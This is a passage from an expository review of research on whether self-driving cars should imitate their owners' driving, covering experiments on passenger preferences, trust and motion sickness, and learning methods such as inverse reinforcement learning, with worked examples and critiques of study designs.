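### Telling people at random that a style is theirs

A better experiment would change what people believe while keeping the ride the same. Participants would first drive manually, then ride several times in a car whose style is close enough to theirs that it could plausibly have learned from them. Before each ride, a computer would randomly tell them that the car had learned either from their driving or from someone else's. If self-image shapes preference, people should rate the same ride higher when they think it is based on their own driving. What they are told should make no difference if they simply assume that a style they like is their own.

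People might also like the label "learned from you" because it sounds like a personal service, regardless of the driving style. A third label, such as "tuned for you by a professional driver", would help check for this. The researchers would also have to ask people afterwards whether they had believed the labels, and tell them the truth.

To test the opposite explanation, the team would need a separate experiment that makes a ride more pleasant without changing how the car drives, perhaps with a better seat or a quieter cabin. If people then say the car drives more like them, liking a ride affects whether they recognise the driving as their own. Both effects could be real. The label experiment would need about 90 people, six times as many as in 2017, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, with each person rating rides under both labels.

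None of the driving experiments described so far assigned such labels, but an experiment reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars* comes fairly close. The researchers introduced 111 people to a virtual driver called Bob. For half of them, the researchers matched Bob's head movements and driving goals, such as comfort or speed, to the participant's own, and blended a photograph of the participant into Bob's face so that half of its shape came from the participant. They concluded that similarity increases trust in a virtual driver.

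The researchers created the similarity before people judged Bob, so this study supports the idea that resemblance can make people favour a car. But they changed several things at once. People might trust a driver who shares their goals because they want those goals pursued, whether or not they see themselves in the driver. Trusting a character is also different from enjoying how a car brakes.

### What a car could ask during set-up

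If people want a car that matches how they think they drive, asking owners to describe their driving is a good start, even when they are wrong. A man who follows too closely but thinks of himself as careful would get a careful car and be happy with it. The weak correlations between self-descriptions and recorded driving would then matter little, because he wouldn't want a car that drives the way he actually does. The designer would still have to decide how many seconds of headway count as "careful."

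If people think whatever driving style they like is their own, how they describe their driving before any ride is much less useful for predicting what they want, because the 2017 study linked their preference to the ride they later picked out as like their own. In that case, the car should let them try several styles and then ask which one they prefer.

The names of preset styles raise the same problem. Shah and colleagues suggest that people may choose a style whose name suits their identity as a driver, but expect the car to behave more cautiously. An owner might choose "sporty" over "defensive" for the same reason they bought a fast car, and then dislike the ride. Letting people try each style before they see its name would reduce this risk.

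The simulator study by Haselberger and colleagues gives little support for choosing a car's driving style by questionnaire. People with higher "angry" scores found the automated rides slightly less comfortable (correlation −.22), and the "careful" score had no significant link with comfort. These correlations combine all the cars, so they show who tends to like being driven by a machine but can't show which style would suit them.

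If a designer wants drivers to describe their own driving, "Are you a careful driver?" is a poor question because nearly everyone will say yes. It would probably be better to ask about things drivers can count or have seen, such as how often they overtake on a normal motorway trip or whether their passengers ever ask them to slow down.

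## Why might someone want to be driven differently from how they drive?

Some people want a car to drive differently from them only because they misjudge how they drive. But in Craig and Nojoumian's survey and Peng and colleagues' simulator study, people favoured a gentler driving style than the one they believed they had, so being a passenger probably changes what they want. Passengers can't accelerate or brake, may not trust the driver, whether human or automated, and feel movements of the car that they didn't choose. They can also read or work on the way, and they don't need any driving skill.

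A designer needs to know which of these causes matters, because some should fade as people get used to the car and others should last. Each cause would also lead passengers to want a different kind of ride.

| Possible cause | How the preferred ride should differ from the person's own driving | What should shrink the difference |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Slower, with more room around the car | A pedal or button that slows the car |
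| Little trust | More cautious in every way | Good experiences with the car |
| No anticipation | Gentler in bends and when braking, but no slower on a straight road | Watching the road |
| Cheaper travel time | Slower, mainly for people with something to do | An urgent appointment |
| Shifted blame | Slower or faster, depending on who is liable | Making the person as liable as when they drive |
| Limited driving ability | Faster or smoother, mainly where driving is difficult | Better driving skills |

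### Losing the pedals

In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed 96 drivers videos filmed from a driver's point of view and asked half to imagine driving and half to imagine being passengers. Those who imagined driving chose speeds 9.97 km/h above the speed in the video, while those who imagined being passengers chose speeds 6.32 km/h above it, according to Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*. Nobody was moving or had any real control, so the 3.65 km/h difference must come from how people thought about the two roles. Horswill and McKenna suggest that an illusion of control makes people comfortable with more risk when they feel in charge.

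The instruction may have changed more than control, though. Someone who imagines being a passenger also has to imagine a driver. They may picture a worse driver than themselves, in which case the cause is a lack of trust rather than a lack of control. Lack of control should also make people want a longer gap to the car in front, because a passenger can't brake if it stops. But the experiment found no significant difference in following distance, overtaking or the gaps in traffic people would accept. With 48 people in each group, it had about a one-in-three chance of missing a difference of half a standard deviation.

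In a survey of 119 people reported in *The Discomfort of Riding Shotgun* (Ittner, Mühlbacher and Weisswange, 2020), 88% had felt uncomfortable in the front passenger seat at least once, most often because the driver followed too closely or drove too fast. Of the 24 who were then interviewed, 15 agreed that they felt exposed as passengers, and 12 of those said this was because they couldn't intervene. The more exposed people had felt on their latest uncomfortable ride, the more uncomfortable they had been (a correlation of .56), but their discomfort was almost unrelated to how much they trusted the driver (.02). It seems that people can trust a driver and still strongly want to be able to brake themselves. However, the sample is small, and people were recalling bad rides, on which the driver may have gone faster or followed more closely than most people ever would.

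Experiments have produced different results on whether people want a longer headway, the gap to the car ahead, when a machine controls it. In *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following* (Siebert, Oehl and colleagues, 2017), participants reported when the gap began or ceased to feel risky or uncomfortable as a simulated car moved closer to the one ahead or further from it. These limits did not differ significantly from the headways people chose when they controlled the pedals. *From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) found that 28 simulator drivers generally wanted a longer headway from cruise control than they kept when driving themselves, though this depended on their driving style. The two results may be compatible, because the first study looked for the shortest gap people would accept and the second asked for the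 gap they preferred.

Full automation may change how people judge the gap to the car ahead. In a doctoral dissertation, Siebert reports that people preferred the same time headway at all speeds when they drove themselves or had assistance, but a shorter one at higher speeds when the car was fully automated. Perhaps passengers judge the gap more by distance than by reaction time, since a fixed gap of 40 metres is 2.9 seconds at 50 km/h but only 1.4 seconds at 100 km/h. If so, a car that copied its owner's usual headway in seconds could seem too close in town and too far back on the motorway.

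### Drivers and passengers on real roads

Starkey and Charlton compared how unsafe drivers and passengers felt on about 180 km of rural road in New Zealand. Thirteen people drove the route, ten rode as passengers while a research assistant drove, and fourteen watched videos of it. At 13 places, a tone prompted them to rate how unsafe they felt from 1 to 10. Drivers gave the lowest ratings and video observers the highest. The difference between drivers and passengers could have been due to chance (p = .075).

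Even if the difference between drivers and passengers was real, it may not have come from a feeling of control. The drivers could slow down whenever they felt uneasy, while the passengers had to accept the assistant's speed, and the team didn't record anyone's speed. The drivers had also held a licence for about eight years longer on average. The video observers' high ratings are a problem for Horswill and McKenna's experiment too, because people may judge risk differently when watching a screen than when riding in a car. Starkey and Charlton urge caution in applying results from videos to real driving.

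An experiment on a test track in Pennsylvania found that people were more careful when they controlled the speed. In *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves*, Dow, Brennan and Parkinson (2018) put participants in the passenger seat of a minivan and drove them round two bends at fixed speeds, which were 40, 45 or 50 mph on the tighter bend. If participants wanted to slow down, they pressed a pedal and the driver stopped the van. Later, they used an accelerator and a brake pedal to signal the driver to change speed, and tried to find the highest speed at which they felt comfortable.

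On the tighter bend, 18 of the 25 people in the analysis accepted the fixed speed without complaint but chose a lower one when they controlled the pedals. Dow and colleagues think people felt responsible for the speed once they were choosing it. They also compared their results with Carol Tan's earlier study of 117 passengers. On the same bend, half of the responses in Tan's study were "uncomfortable" at about 50 mph, while the typical speed people chose with the pedals was 42 mph.

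There are other explanations. On the fixed-speed rides, doing nothing counted as being comfortable, and some people may have put up with a fast bend rather than stop the van. When participants had the pedals, any delay in the driver's response would have given them good reason to leave a margin. The team also excluded three people, probably the boldest, who had held the accelerator to the floor for a whole trial. The comparison with Tan's study is weaker still, because Dow and colleagues used a different vehicle, an old minivan that lurched as it changed gear at low speeds.

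The findings of Horswill and McKenna and those of Dow and colleagues may both be right. In Horswill and McKenna's experiment, all participants chose a speed, and imagining themselves as passengers made them choose a lower one. The participants in Dow and colleagues' minivan were all passengers, and were more careful when choosing a speed than when accepting one. Passengers who are asked to set an automated car's speed may therefore choose a lower speed than the fastest they would happily have accepted.

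### Trust, in kilometres per hour

Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked 103 people to imagine being in a level 3 car, where they could read until the car needed them to take over. The online questionnaire described 12 combinations of road, weather and traffic. For each, they gave the speed they would like the car to drive, and then the speed they would drive themselves.

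They wanted the car to drive slightly slower in all 12. The difference averaged about 3.5 km/h on motorways, 2.8 km/h on secondary roads, 3.0 km/h in town and 3.1 km/h overall. That is about 3% of people's own speed on motorways and over 6% in town.

The difference depended on trust in automated cars, which people rated from 1 to 5. Delmas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the answers:

difference in km/h = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

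People with the lowest level of trust wanted the car to drive 7.8 km/h slower than they would. At the highest level, the fitted line puts the preferred speed 0.2 km/h above their own, which is practically the same. Trust explained about 15% of the variation between people.

People who trusted the car completely wanted it to go as fast as they would, even though they weren't driving. This counts against lack of control as the main reason for wanting a slower car. However, a level 3 car lets people take over, so they hadn't fully given up control. Participants also rated their trust after choosing all the speeds, so some may have concluded that they didn't trust the car much because they had just asked for a slow one.

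Delmas and colleagues asked participants to imagine both speeds, and told them that neither they nor the car would be penalized for speeding. That instruction rules out fear of fines as the reason for the difference, but it may have raised the speeds participants gave for themselves. Answering the two questions together may also have led participants to think the answers should differ.

*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) reports a simulator experiment in which 20 young adults chose a comfortable speed on a rural road, both when driving by hand and when the car steered and controlled its own speed. Their speeds averaged 99.0 km/h by hand and 95.7 km/h with automation. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is close to the 3.5 km/h that Delmas and colleagues found for motorways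 and the 3.65 km/h difference between imagined drivers and passengers. People who chose a high speed by hand also tended to choose one for the car (a correlation of .89), so a car that drove 3 km/h slower than each person did by hand would have suited most of them. But the researchers had warned participants that the automation was not fully reliable, which was a good reason to slow down. When Razmi Rad and colleagues let people switch between manual and automated driving, speeds were slightly higher with automation.

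The effect of trust is easier to see when the driving stays the same and only the driver changes. Ittner and colleagues describe a simulator study in which people rated a defensive human driver more favourably than a defensive automated car. The two drove equivalently, and people were passengers in both cases, so neither the car's motion nor a lack of control over it can explain the result.

### Feeling a turn before knowing about it

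Drivers expect each of the car's movements, such as slowing down when they brake, because they cause it, but passengers may have no warning, especially if they are reading. *The (in)effectiveness of anticipatory vibrotactile cues in mitigating motion sickness* explains one theory that motion sickness comes from a mismatch between the motion people sense and the motion they expect.

Rolnick and Lubow tested whether being in control reduces motion sickness in *Why is the driver rarely motion sick?* (1991) by rotating 22 pairs of people. One person in each pair controlled the rotation and their head movements, and the other passively experienced the same motion. The person in control had significantly fewer symptoms. Rolnick and Lubow had tried to make the motion equally predictable for both, so being in control may help in a way that a warning can't.

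Drivers rarely get carsick, but 46% of passengers do, according to *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*. Looking away from the road makes the sickness worse. In *Objective and subjective responses to motion sickness*, passengers who could see only the inside of the car had an average sickness score of 4.2 out of 10, compared with 2.3 for those who could see out. Two thirds of those without a view had to stop early, twice the share among those who could see out.

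It is less clear how much advance warning helps. *Reducing motion sickness during simulated astronaut post-spaceflight water landings* tested people who were moved as if they were floating on waves. After an hour, 90% of those who saw cues about the coming motion had avoided repeated moderate nausea, compared with 33% of those without cues. But in related work, 78% avoided it with visual cues that gave no advance information, and the difference from 90% was not significant. Just seeing the motion may provide most of the benefit.

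If passengers need to anticipate the car's movements, that would explain why they prefer gentle motion much more consistently than low speed or long headways. A car holding 120 km/h on a straight road exerts hardly any force on its passengers, so it only needs to drive more gently than they would when it turns, brakes or accelerates.

*Optimal Lateral Acceleration for Different Levels of Automated Driving* separates this cause from lack of control better than the other experiments. On a test track, 28 people sat in the driver's seat and went round five bends with sideways accelerations of 2, 3 and 4 metres per second squared. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, those would be speeds of about 51, 62 and 72 km/h. People rated each ride from too slow to too fast, at automation levels 1 and 4. At level 4 they sometimes had another activity to do.

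People often found the gentlest ride too slow in bends, but handing over more of the driving, at level 4 rather than level 1, made this complaint less common. When people at level 4 had another activity, they complained even less about slow bends and more about fast ones. They had the same control with or without the activity, so control can't explain the effect of the activity. The middle setting often seemed the best compromise, but no single setting was right for every bend and situation.

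Many experiments are too short to show the full effect of motion on comfort. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that motion sickness builds up over a journey and that the car's acceleration at any one moment isn't enough to predict it. A person could enjoy a brisk 40-second overtake in a simulator but feel ill after half an hour of similar driving. People also differ widely in how easily they get sick, and their own driving style reveals little about this because drivers seldom get sick.

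### Cheaper time and shifted blame

If people can work or read in the car, they mind a longer journey less. In a simple model, the burden of each kilometre is T/s for time plus ks² for risk and discomfort, where s is the speed, T is the burden of an hour spent travelling, and k is a constant. The total is lowest when s³ = T/(2k). If being able to read halves T, the best speed falls by 21%, for example from 120 to 95 km/h.

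That is far more than people have asked for. Participants in the study by Delmas and colleagues knew they could do other things in the car, but on the motorway they wanted it to drive only 3% more slowly than they would. In the model, a fall of just 9% in T would produce this. Perhaps they didn't think about how they would use the time, or expected to dislike the journey almost as much as before. The model's assumption that discomfort grows with the square of speed is only a guess, but with any similar formula a large fall in T would produce a large drop in speed.

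On the test track, people with another activity may have accepted a slower speed through bends because they minded a longer trip less or because they had looked away from the road. An experiment could separate these causes by giving some people an audiobook and others a printed book. Both groups would have something to do, but only the readers would have to look away from the road. If the listeners also wanted a slower car, the likely cause would be that they minded the extra time less.

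There is even less evidence on blame. Owners who must pay the car's speeding fines, as Tesla's customers do, have a reason to want it to drive slower than they would, because they can't check each of its decisions. If the manufacturer paid, they might want it to drive faster. The minivan experiment suggests that people become careful when they feel responsible for the speed, but it didn't change who was liable. Researchers could test this in a simulator by randomly choosing whether the participant or the car's maker loses money for speeding.

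### People who drive more slowly than they would like

Some people drive slowly because driving is hard for them. Delmas and colleagues draw on a model by the psychologist Ray Fuller, in which driving becomes difficult when its demands approach what the driver can manage, and the driver can slow down to make it easier. A passenger doesn't need to make driving easier, which could explain why older people in the Chemnitz simulator enjoyed rides faster than their own driving.

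If ability matters, the difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven should depend on how hard the road is to drive. For example, people who slow down a lot in heavy rain should want a capable car to slow down less. The average answers in Delmas and colleagues' survey don't show this pattern. On the motorway, people reduced their own speed by 21.2 km/h in heavy rain and wanted the car to slow down by 21.7 km/h. But the average age was 41, so any older people who wanted a faster car would have had little effect on the average. Rain may also make people trust the car less, which would hide the effect of ability.

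Lack of skill can also make someone's driving rougher than they would like. A driver who notices red lights late will brake hard even if they dislike it. Driving lessons might bring that driver's style closer to the ride they want, but lessons wouldn't help a passenger who wants gentle braking so they can read.

### What should fade with experience?

Distrust is the cause most likely to fade. Saljoqi and colleagues found that using cruise control in the simulator increased people's trust in automated vehicles, but that people felt less safe when the available headways didn't suit them. More time in the car may therefore not help if the rides are unpleasant. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich also concluded from a review that trust depends on the order and quality of people's experiences as well as their length.

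One safe automated ride seems to do little to make people more comfortable a year later. In *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, Beggiato and colleagues brought 28 people back to a simulator after a year to repeat the same automated drive through a city. Average discomfort was almost the same at each point in the drive, and those who had been most uncomfortable the first time generally were again (a correlation of .71). Of the personal characteristics the team measured, initial trust was most closely related to discomfort, with more trusting people feeling less of it.

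Beggiato and colleagues think people could still become more comfortable by regularly using their own automated car, but expect some discomfort to remain where people can't tell whether the car has detected something, such as a red light. A display could help by showing that the car has detected the light and is about to slow down. If people wanted less caution with the display, that would suggest they had been worried about what the car could detect rather than about having no pedals.

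Dow and colleagues also found that people didn't choose higher speeds as they got to know the bends over 12 trials in one session. But one session with a human driver is weak evidence of how people would feel after months in an automated car.

People have been passengers of human drivers for a long time, and many are still uneasy. Those interviewed by Ittner and colleagues felt uncomfortable on about 20% of their rides, on average. Of the people who reported discomfort with taxi drivers, 33% felt it on more than half of such rides, compared with 14% of those who reported it with family or friends. Knowing the driver may explain the difference, but so may being able to choose which friends to ride with.

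The effects of motion will probably last longer than distrust. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* that repeated exposure may help people get used to the motion, but people who trust the car more may also look away from the road more. They could end up wanting the car to go faster on straight roads and take bends more gently. People may also mind travel time even less as they learn to work in the car, and limited driving ability could matter more as they age or get out of practice.

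To find out why people want to be driven differently, researchers could lend them an adjustable automated car for several months and record their settings for speed, headway, braking and cornering. If the main cause is distrust, all the settings should move towards the person's own driving during the first weeks. If the main cause is that passengers can't anticipate the car's movements, braking and cornering should stay gentle, especially on journeys when they read. If the main cause is that passengers can use travel time for other things, they should choose lower speeds when they have work to do and higher speeds when they are late.

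## What can a car learn from its owner's own driving?

Some cars already learn a driving style from their owners. GoAuto's *Hyundai brings AI to adaptive cruise control* (2019) described a cruise control that imitates the driver's habits. According to Hyundai, it records how far the driver stays behind other cars, how hard they accelerate and how quickly they respond to traffic. It distinguishes more than 10,000 patterns and avoids learning unsafe habits. *Based on driving style*, a page in a Kia owner's manual, describes a similar setting. The car learns only while the owner is driving, and the owner can adjust the learned style by hand.

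Recordings like these are good evidence of how one person's driving differs from another's, but they don't show how the owner's wishes change when the car takes over, so even a better algorithm couldn't learn this from them. A car can still use the recordings for a first guess if it has another way to find out how the owner wants to be driven.

### Copying what the driver does

Behavioural cloning treats driving as a prediction problem. The recording contains many situations, each paired with the driver's action, and a program searches for a function f that minimises the sum of (action − f(situation))².

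Suppose a driver meets the same motorway traffic five times and keeps headways of 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 seconds. A program that minimises total squared error would predict 1.5 seconds, which gives an error of 0.10. It would not predict 2.0 seconds, which gives an error of 1.35, even if the driver would prefer that gap as a passenger.

A designer also can't tell from the function why the driver keeps a 1.5-second gap. The driver may dislike being close to other cars or dislike others moving into the gap, and is most likely balancing the two. A designer who knew how much each mattered to the driver could work out what the driver would do on an unfamiliar road.

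### Inferring what the driver cares about

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover those terms. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022) traces the method to Ng and Russell and describes how Abbeel and Ng used it to learn five driving styles on a simulated highway. Kuderer and colleagues later applied it to recordings from a real highway, and the styles it learned for two drivers differed in average acceleration and jerk. The method can therefore tell drivers apart, but this doesn't show that either driver would like being driven in the style it learned from them.

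A widely used version comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It describes each possible drive by a list of features, such as how long the drive takes, how close the car gets to others and how hard it brakes. Each feature f has a weight w, and the weighted sum is the drive's reward. The probability that the person chooses a particular drive is

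P(drive) = exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible drives, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two drives with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a drive about 2.7 times as likely. People usually choose drives that are good by their own standards, but the formula allows for lapses.

In a small example, the driver chooses only the headway h. A long headway lets other cars move in and makes the driver feel held up, while a short one is unnerving. Let the reward be −h − b/h, where b is how much the driver minds being close to the car ahead. The features are h and 1/h, with weights −1 and −b. If only four headways are available, the formula gives these probabilities for two values of b.

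| Headway (s) | Reward if b = 2.25 | Probability | Reward if b = 4 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −3.25 | 25% | −5.00 | 13% |
| 1.5 | −3.00 | 32% | −4.17 | 29% |
| 2.0 | −3.13 | 28% | −4.00 | 34% |
| 3.0 | −3.75 | 15% | −4.33 | 24% |

To learn b from a recording, the algorithm starts with a guess, say b = 4, which implies that 1/h should average 0.57. If the driver's b is really 2.25, the recorded average will be about 0.65, because this driver stays closer to other cars than the guess predicts. The algorithm then lowers b until the predicted average matches the recorded one. Real drives have far too many possibilities to add up in Z, so *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a limited set of generated candidate drives instead.

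Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on route choice, using more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips that the algorithm had not learned from, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the quickest route. The learned weights reflect the taxi drivers' preferences. Their passengers may have preferred other routes, but the GPS recordings would not show that.

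If a driver's reward is a weighted sum of the features, matching their average features mathematically guarantees that the learned behaviour is as good as the demonstrated behaviour by the driver's own standards, whatever the true weights are. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the exact weights remain uncertain, because many sets can explain the same behaviour. If every weight were zero, for example, all drives would be equally good and any recording would count as optimal.

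The guarantee is reassuring for a person at the wheel. To use the same weights for a passenger, a designer must also assume that people judge a ride by the weights that guide their own driving. The mathematics doesn't depend on this assumption or provide evidence for it. Basu describes the assumption as implicit in personalising cars from demonstrations.

### A perfect copy at the wrong distance

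If any headway h is possible, the reward −h − b/h is highest where its slope, −1 + b/h², is zero, which is at h = √b. Suppose a driver named Ines has b = 2.25 when she drives, so she keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds. As a passenger she minds closeness more and has b = 4, so she wants 2 seconds. An algorithm that learns perfectly from her driving finds b = 2.25 and keeps 1.5 seconds when she is a passenger.

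Recording more of her driving doesn't help. If her headway typically varies by 0.3 seconds from one occasion to the next, nine recordings establish her average to within about 0.1 seconds and 900 to within about 0.01. The estimate gets closer to 1.5 seconds, which is half a second shorter than the headway she wants.

A cleverer algorithm would have the same problem. Suppose Ines has a neighbour who drives exactly as she does but, unlike her, also wants 1.5 seconds as a passenger. Their recordings are identical, so any method that uses only recordings must make their cars drive the same way, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

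How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. At a headway of h seconds, Ines loses (h − 2)²/h points of reward compared with her ideal ride. She loses only 0.17 points at 1.5 seconds, but would lose 1 point at 1.0 seconds. With a car that kept 1.8 seconds for every customer, she would lose only 0.02 points, so it would suit her better than a car that copied her driving exactly.

The half-second is only an illustration. Experiments have often found that the extra headway people want with automation is much smaller. But the same argument applies to braking or cornering, where the evidence that people want a gentler ride is stronger.

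The passenger's formula may also differ in its terms, not just its weights. If passengers judge the gap partly in metres, as Siebert's results suggest, the second term should contain the distance, which is speed v multiplied by h. The reward becomes −h − c/(vh), where c is how much the passenger minds a short distance, and the best headway is √(c/v). A passenger who wants 2.0 seconds at 50 km/h would then want 1.4 seconds at 100 km/h. If that person always keeps 1.5 seconds as a driver, recordings of their driving contain no evidence that the headway they want as a passenger depends on speed.

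### Asking drivers to show the ride they want

An obvious fix is to ask people to demonstrate how they would like to be driven. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, tried this on a motorway near Stuttgart. Fifty-nine Mercedes-Benz employees who didn't work on driver assistance took part, but traffic jams and equipment failures reduced the sample to 42. Participants drove an S-Class manually along the first half of a 71-kilometre route. The team didn't tell them how to drive or mention the recording equipment in the boot. For the way back, the team asked them to drive as they would want a level 3 car to drive.

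Each drive got a score from 0 (defensive) to 1 (aggressive). Higher scores mean less caution, unlike in Basu and colleagues' score. The score averages four rescaled measurements: top speed where there was no limit, typical time gap to the car ahead, the share of time that gap was under a second, and the share of time above the speed limit. To anchor the scale, the team added two invented drivers. The very defensive one reached 115 km/h, kept a gap of 2.5 seconds and never broke the limit. The very aggressive one reached 180 km/h, kept a gap of 1.0 second and was above the limit 80% of the time.

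People's normal driving averaged 0.38, and the style they demonstrated averaged 0.36. The difference was not significant (p = .27), and the study was large enough to rule out a big difference. Based on the published figures, the average shift towards caution was probably less than 0.09, even allowing for rounding.

The participants then rode the same route in the passenger seat of another S-Class. The team presented it as a level 3 car, though it used level 2 systems and a safety driver sat at the wheel. It obeyed every speed limit, never exceeded 130 km/h and kept a gap of one to two seconds. Its score averaged 0.18, far below the 0.36 the participants had demonstrated. When the team asked which styles they would prefer in a level 3 car, 26 of the 42 included the style they had just experienced among their choices.

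This suggests that some people, though perhaps not many, like a car to drive more defensively than they do. People could tick several styles, so choosing the car's style didn't mean rejecting their own. Vasile and colleagues also classed 23 participants as already driving much like the car. If all 23 chose its style, only three of the 26 who chose it were among the 19 who drove clearly more aggressively. But the team defined "much like the car" so loosely that a driver who scored 0.34 could count as similar to a car that scored 0.18, so some of the 23 may have chosen a more cautious style than their own.

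A demonstration might fail for two reasons. People demonstrating a ride still control the pedals and know when they are about to brake. If Ines tries to show the gap she wants as a passenger, 1.5 seconds may feel right because she is driving. The participants also gave their demonstration before riding in the automated car, so they had to guess what they would like.

The drivers seem to have known that driving feels different from the passenger seat. On a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (sporty), they rated their own driving 2.62 and thought a co-driver would rate it 2.90, a significant difference. Yet they barely changed their speeds and gaps when demonstrating a ride for themselves as passengers. They may have changed something else. None of the four measurements covers braking, cornering or jerk, so someone who demonstrated a much smoother ride at the same speed would have had the same score.

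Another possibility is that people demonstrated their own style because they wanted it. The comfort ratings give this some support. On a scale from −3 to +3, the 23 people whose style was similar to the car's rated its comfort 2.26 on average, while the 19 who drove more aggressively than the car rated it 1.83. This is evidence against the idea that everyone prefers a gentler ride than their own, because the second group got one and was less comfortable than the first.

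But the difference is hard to interpret. Nobody rode in a copy of their own driving or in any car bolder than the defensive one, so the 19 might have given their own style an even lower rating. A careful car may also please careful drivers more easily. The test treated more than 2,500 ratings from 42 people as independent. The correlation between comfort and the difference in style was only .09, and safety ratings showed no such link.

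Some complaints were about the car's choice of lane. People who left the car's style off their list gave its lane choice an average comfort rating of −1.21, compared with 0.21 among those who included that style. Some wanted the car to move left to go faster, and others wanted it to return to the right, as German traffic rules require. A car that copied only its owner's headway and speed would not have satisfied them.

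The test also offered only one automated style. The safety driver was in plain view, and although the team asked participants to ignore the driver, having a trained person at the wheel could have made any ride feel safer. Participants were also judging their employer's car. To find out whether demonstrations help, researchers could record people's normal and demonstrated drives and have them ride through both as passengers, without telling them which was which. If people preferred the demonstrated version, it would be worth asking owners for a demonstration.

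### Driving as a first guess

Recordings of a person's driving can be useful even if the car shouldn't copy it. For example, the German Aerospace Center's predictor used such recordings to choose among ready-made overtaking styles.

The simplest correction is a formula that a designer fits to people who have both driven and chosen a ride. In the experiment by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, the comfortable speeds that 20 people chose by hand and with automation had a correlation of .89. The published averages and standard errors then give this line of best fit, in km/h:

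automated speed = 95.7 + 0.77 × (manual speed − 99.0)

Based on recordings of its owner's driving, a car would drive at 104 km/h for someone who drives at 110, and at 89 km/h for someone who drives at 90. These predictions would typically be off by about 3 km/h, compared with about 6 km/h if everyone got the average of 95.7 km/h.

That is probably too optimistic for new drivers, because the line was fitted to the same 20 people it predicts. At least one of the published figures must be wrong. With such a high correlation and such small standard errors, the average difference of 3.3 km/h should be clearly significant, with a t value of about 4.4, but the paper gives 0.55.

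A formula for the whole group can't identify people whose preferences as passengers differ from their own driving by an unusual amount, but the car can correct the formula's estimate with evidence from their rides. Suppose earlier customers wanted headways 0.3 seconds longer than their own on average, and this difference typically varied by 0.3 seconds between people. The car would start Ines at 1.8 seconds. If she then sets it to 2.0, and a single setting typically misses her true preference by 0.3 seconds too, the two figures deserve equal weight and the best estimate is 1.9. Four such settings would bring it to 1.96, a correction that 900 recordings of her driving could not provide.

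*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) gives driving data a similar secondary role. Its system learns by asking passengers which of two rides they prefer. In the test scenario, this took an impractical number of rides when the system had more than three settings to learn, and some of the rides could be very uncomfortable.

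They therefore started the system off with artificial answers. They built a statistical model of how people drive a route and used it to answer questions about pairs of simulated rides, always choosing the more humanlike ride. The system treats these answers as much noisier than the passenger's, so each one has little influence when the passenger disagrees. For example, suppose the system predicts that the passenger will choose the better of two rides 84% of the time. If it assumes five times as much noise in the artificial answers, it predicts that they will favour that ride only 58% of the time.

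Theiner and colleagues also used only artificial answers about pairs of very different rides. These answers steer the search away from bad rides without confining it to the most humanlike ones. In simulation, the system found a good style faster and tried fewer bad ones. No passengers took part, so the result shows only that the method can work if real preferences resemble the simulated ones.

A car's initial setting can also affect which setting people choose. In *Behavioural aspects of automatic vehicle guidance*, people chose a comfortable following gap while a simulated car drove itself. They settled on an average of 0.70 seconds when the gap started out very short and 1.46 seconds when it started out long. The overall average of about 1.1 seconds was similar to the gaps people keep in normal traffic, which is some evidence for copying an owner's gap. But a car that starts at its owner's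 usual gap may stay near it because the owner stops adjusting once the ride is tolerable. Starting some trips with a longer gap and others with a shorter one would help a designer tell whether the owner prefers the usual gap or just tolerates it.

### A copy with adjustable aggressiveness

*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) builds a correction into the learning method. A neural network summarises each person's driving style in three numbers. It uses these numbers and the surrounding traffic to predict how far the person would stay behind another car, how fast they would go and when they would change lane. Ordinary controllers then drive the car to match these predictions, with safety limits on following distance.

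The three numbers represent each person as a point in three-dimensional space. The team also trained the network to use these numbers to predict the person's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving, which runs from 11 to 55. This gives the space a direction in which aggressiveness rises. A designer can make a bolder or gentler version of someone's style by moving their point forward or back along that direction. Moving the point at right angles to it should change other habits but not aggressiveness.

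The team trained the network on the driving of 30 people, who each drove for ten minutes in a moving simulator, on a highway with light traffic and two lanes in their direction. Four were professional drivers who also demonstrated aggressive and cautious styles. Without changing the network further, the team then used it to learn the three numbers for 24 new people. Each of them rode with a copy of their own driving style, one version 15 points more aggressive, one 15 points more cautious and one shifted at right angles.

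The copy reproduced people's speed with 94% accuracy, and their headway and number of lane changes with about 80% accuracy. As intended, the aggressive version drove faster and changed lanes more often than the copy, while the cautious version drove slower and changed lanes less often. People noticed the difference.

Participants disagreed about which version they liked. More than 20% preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. The results also varied by question, with 37.5% finding the aggressive version more comfortable than the copy. This is evidence against giving everyone either a copy of their own driving or a more cautious version of it. The 15-point shift is about a third of the questionnaire's range, so people who wanted a slightly gentler ride may have chosen the copy because the cautious version was gentler than they wanted.

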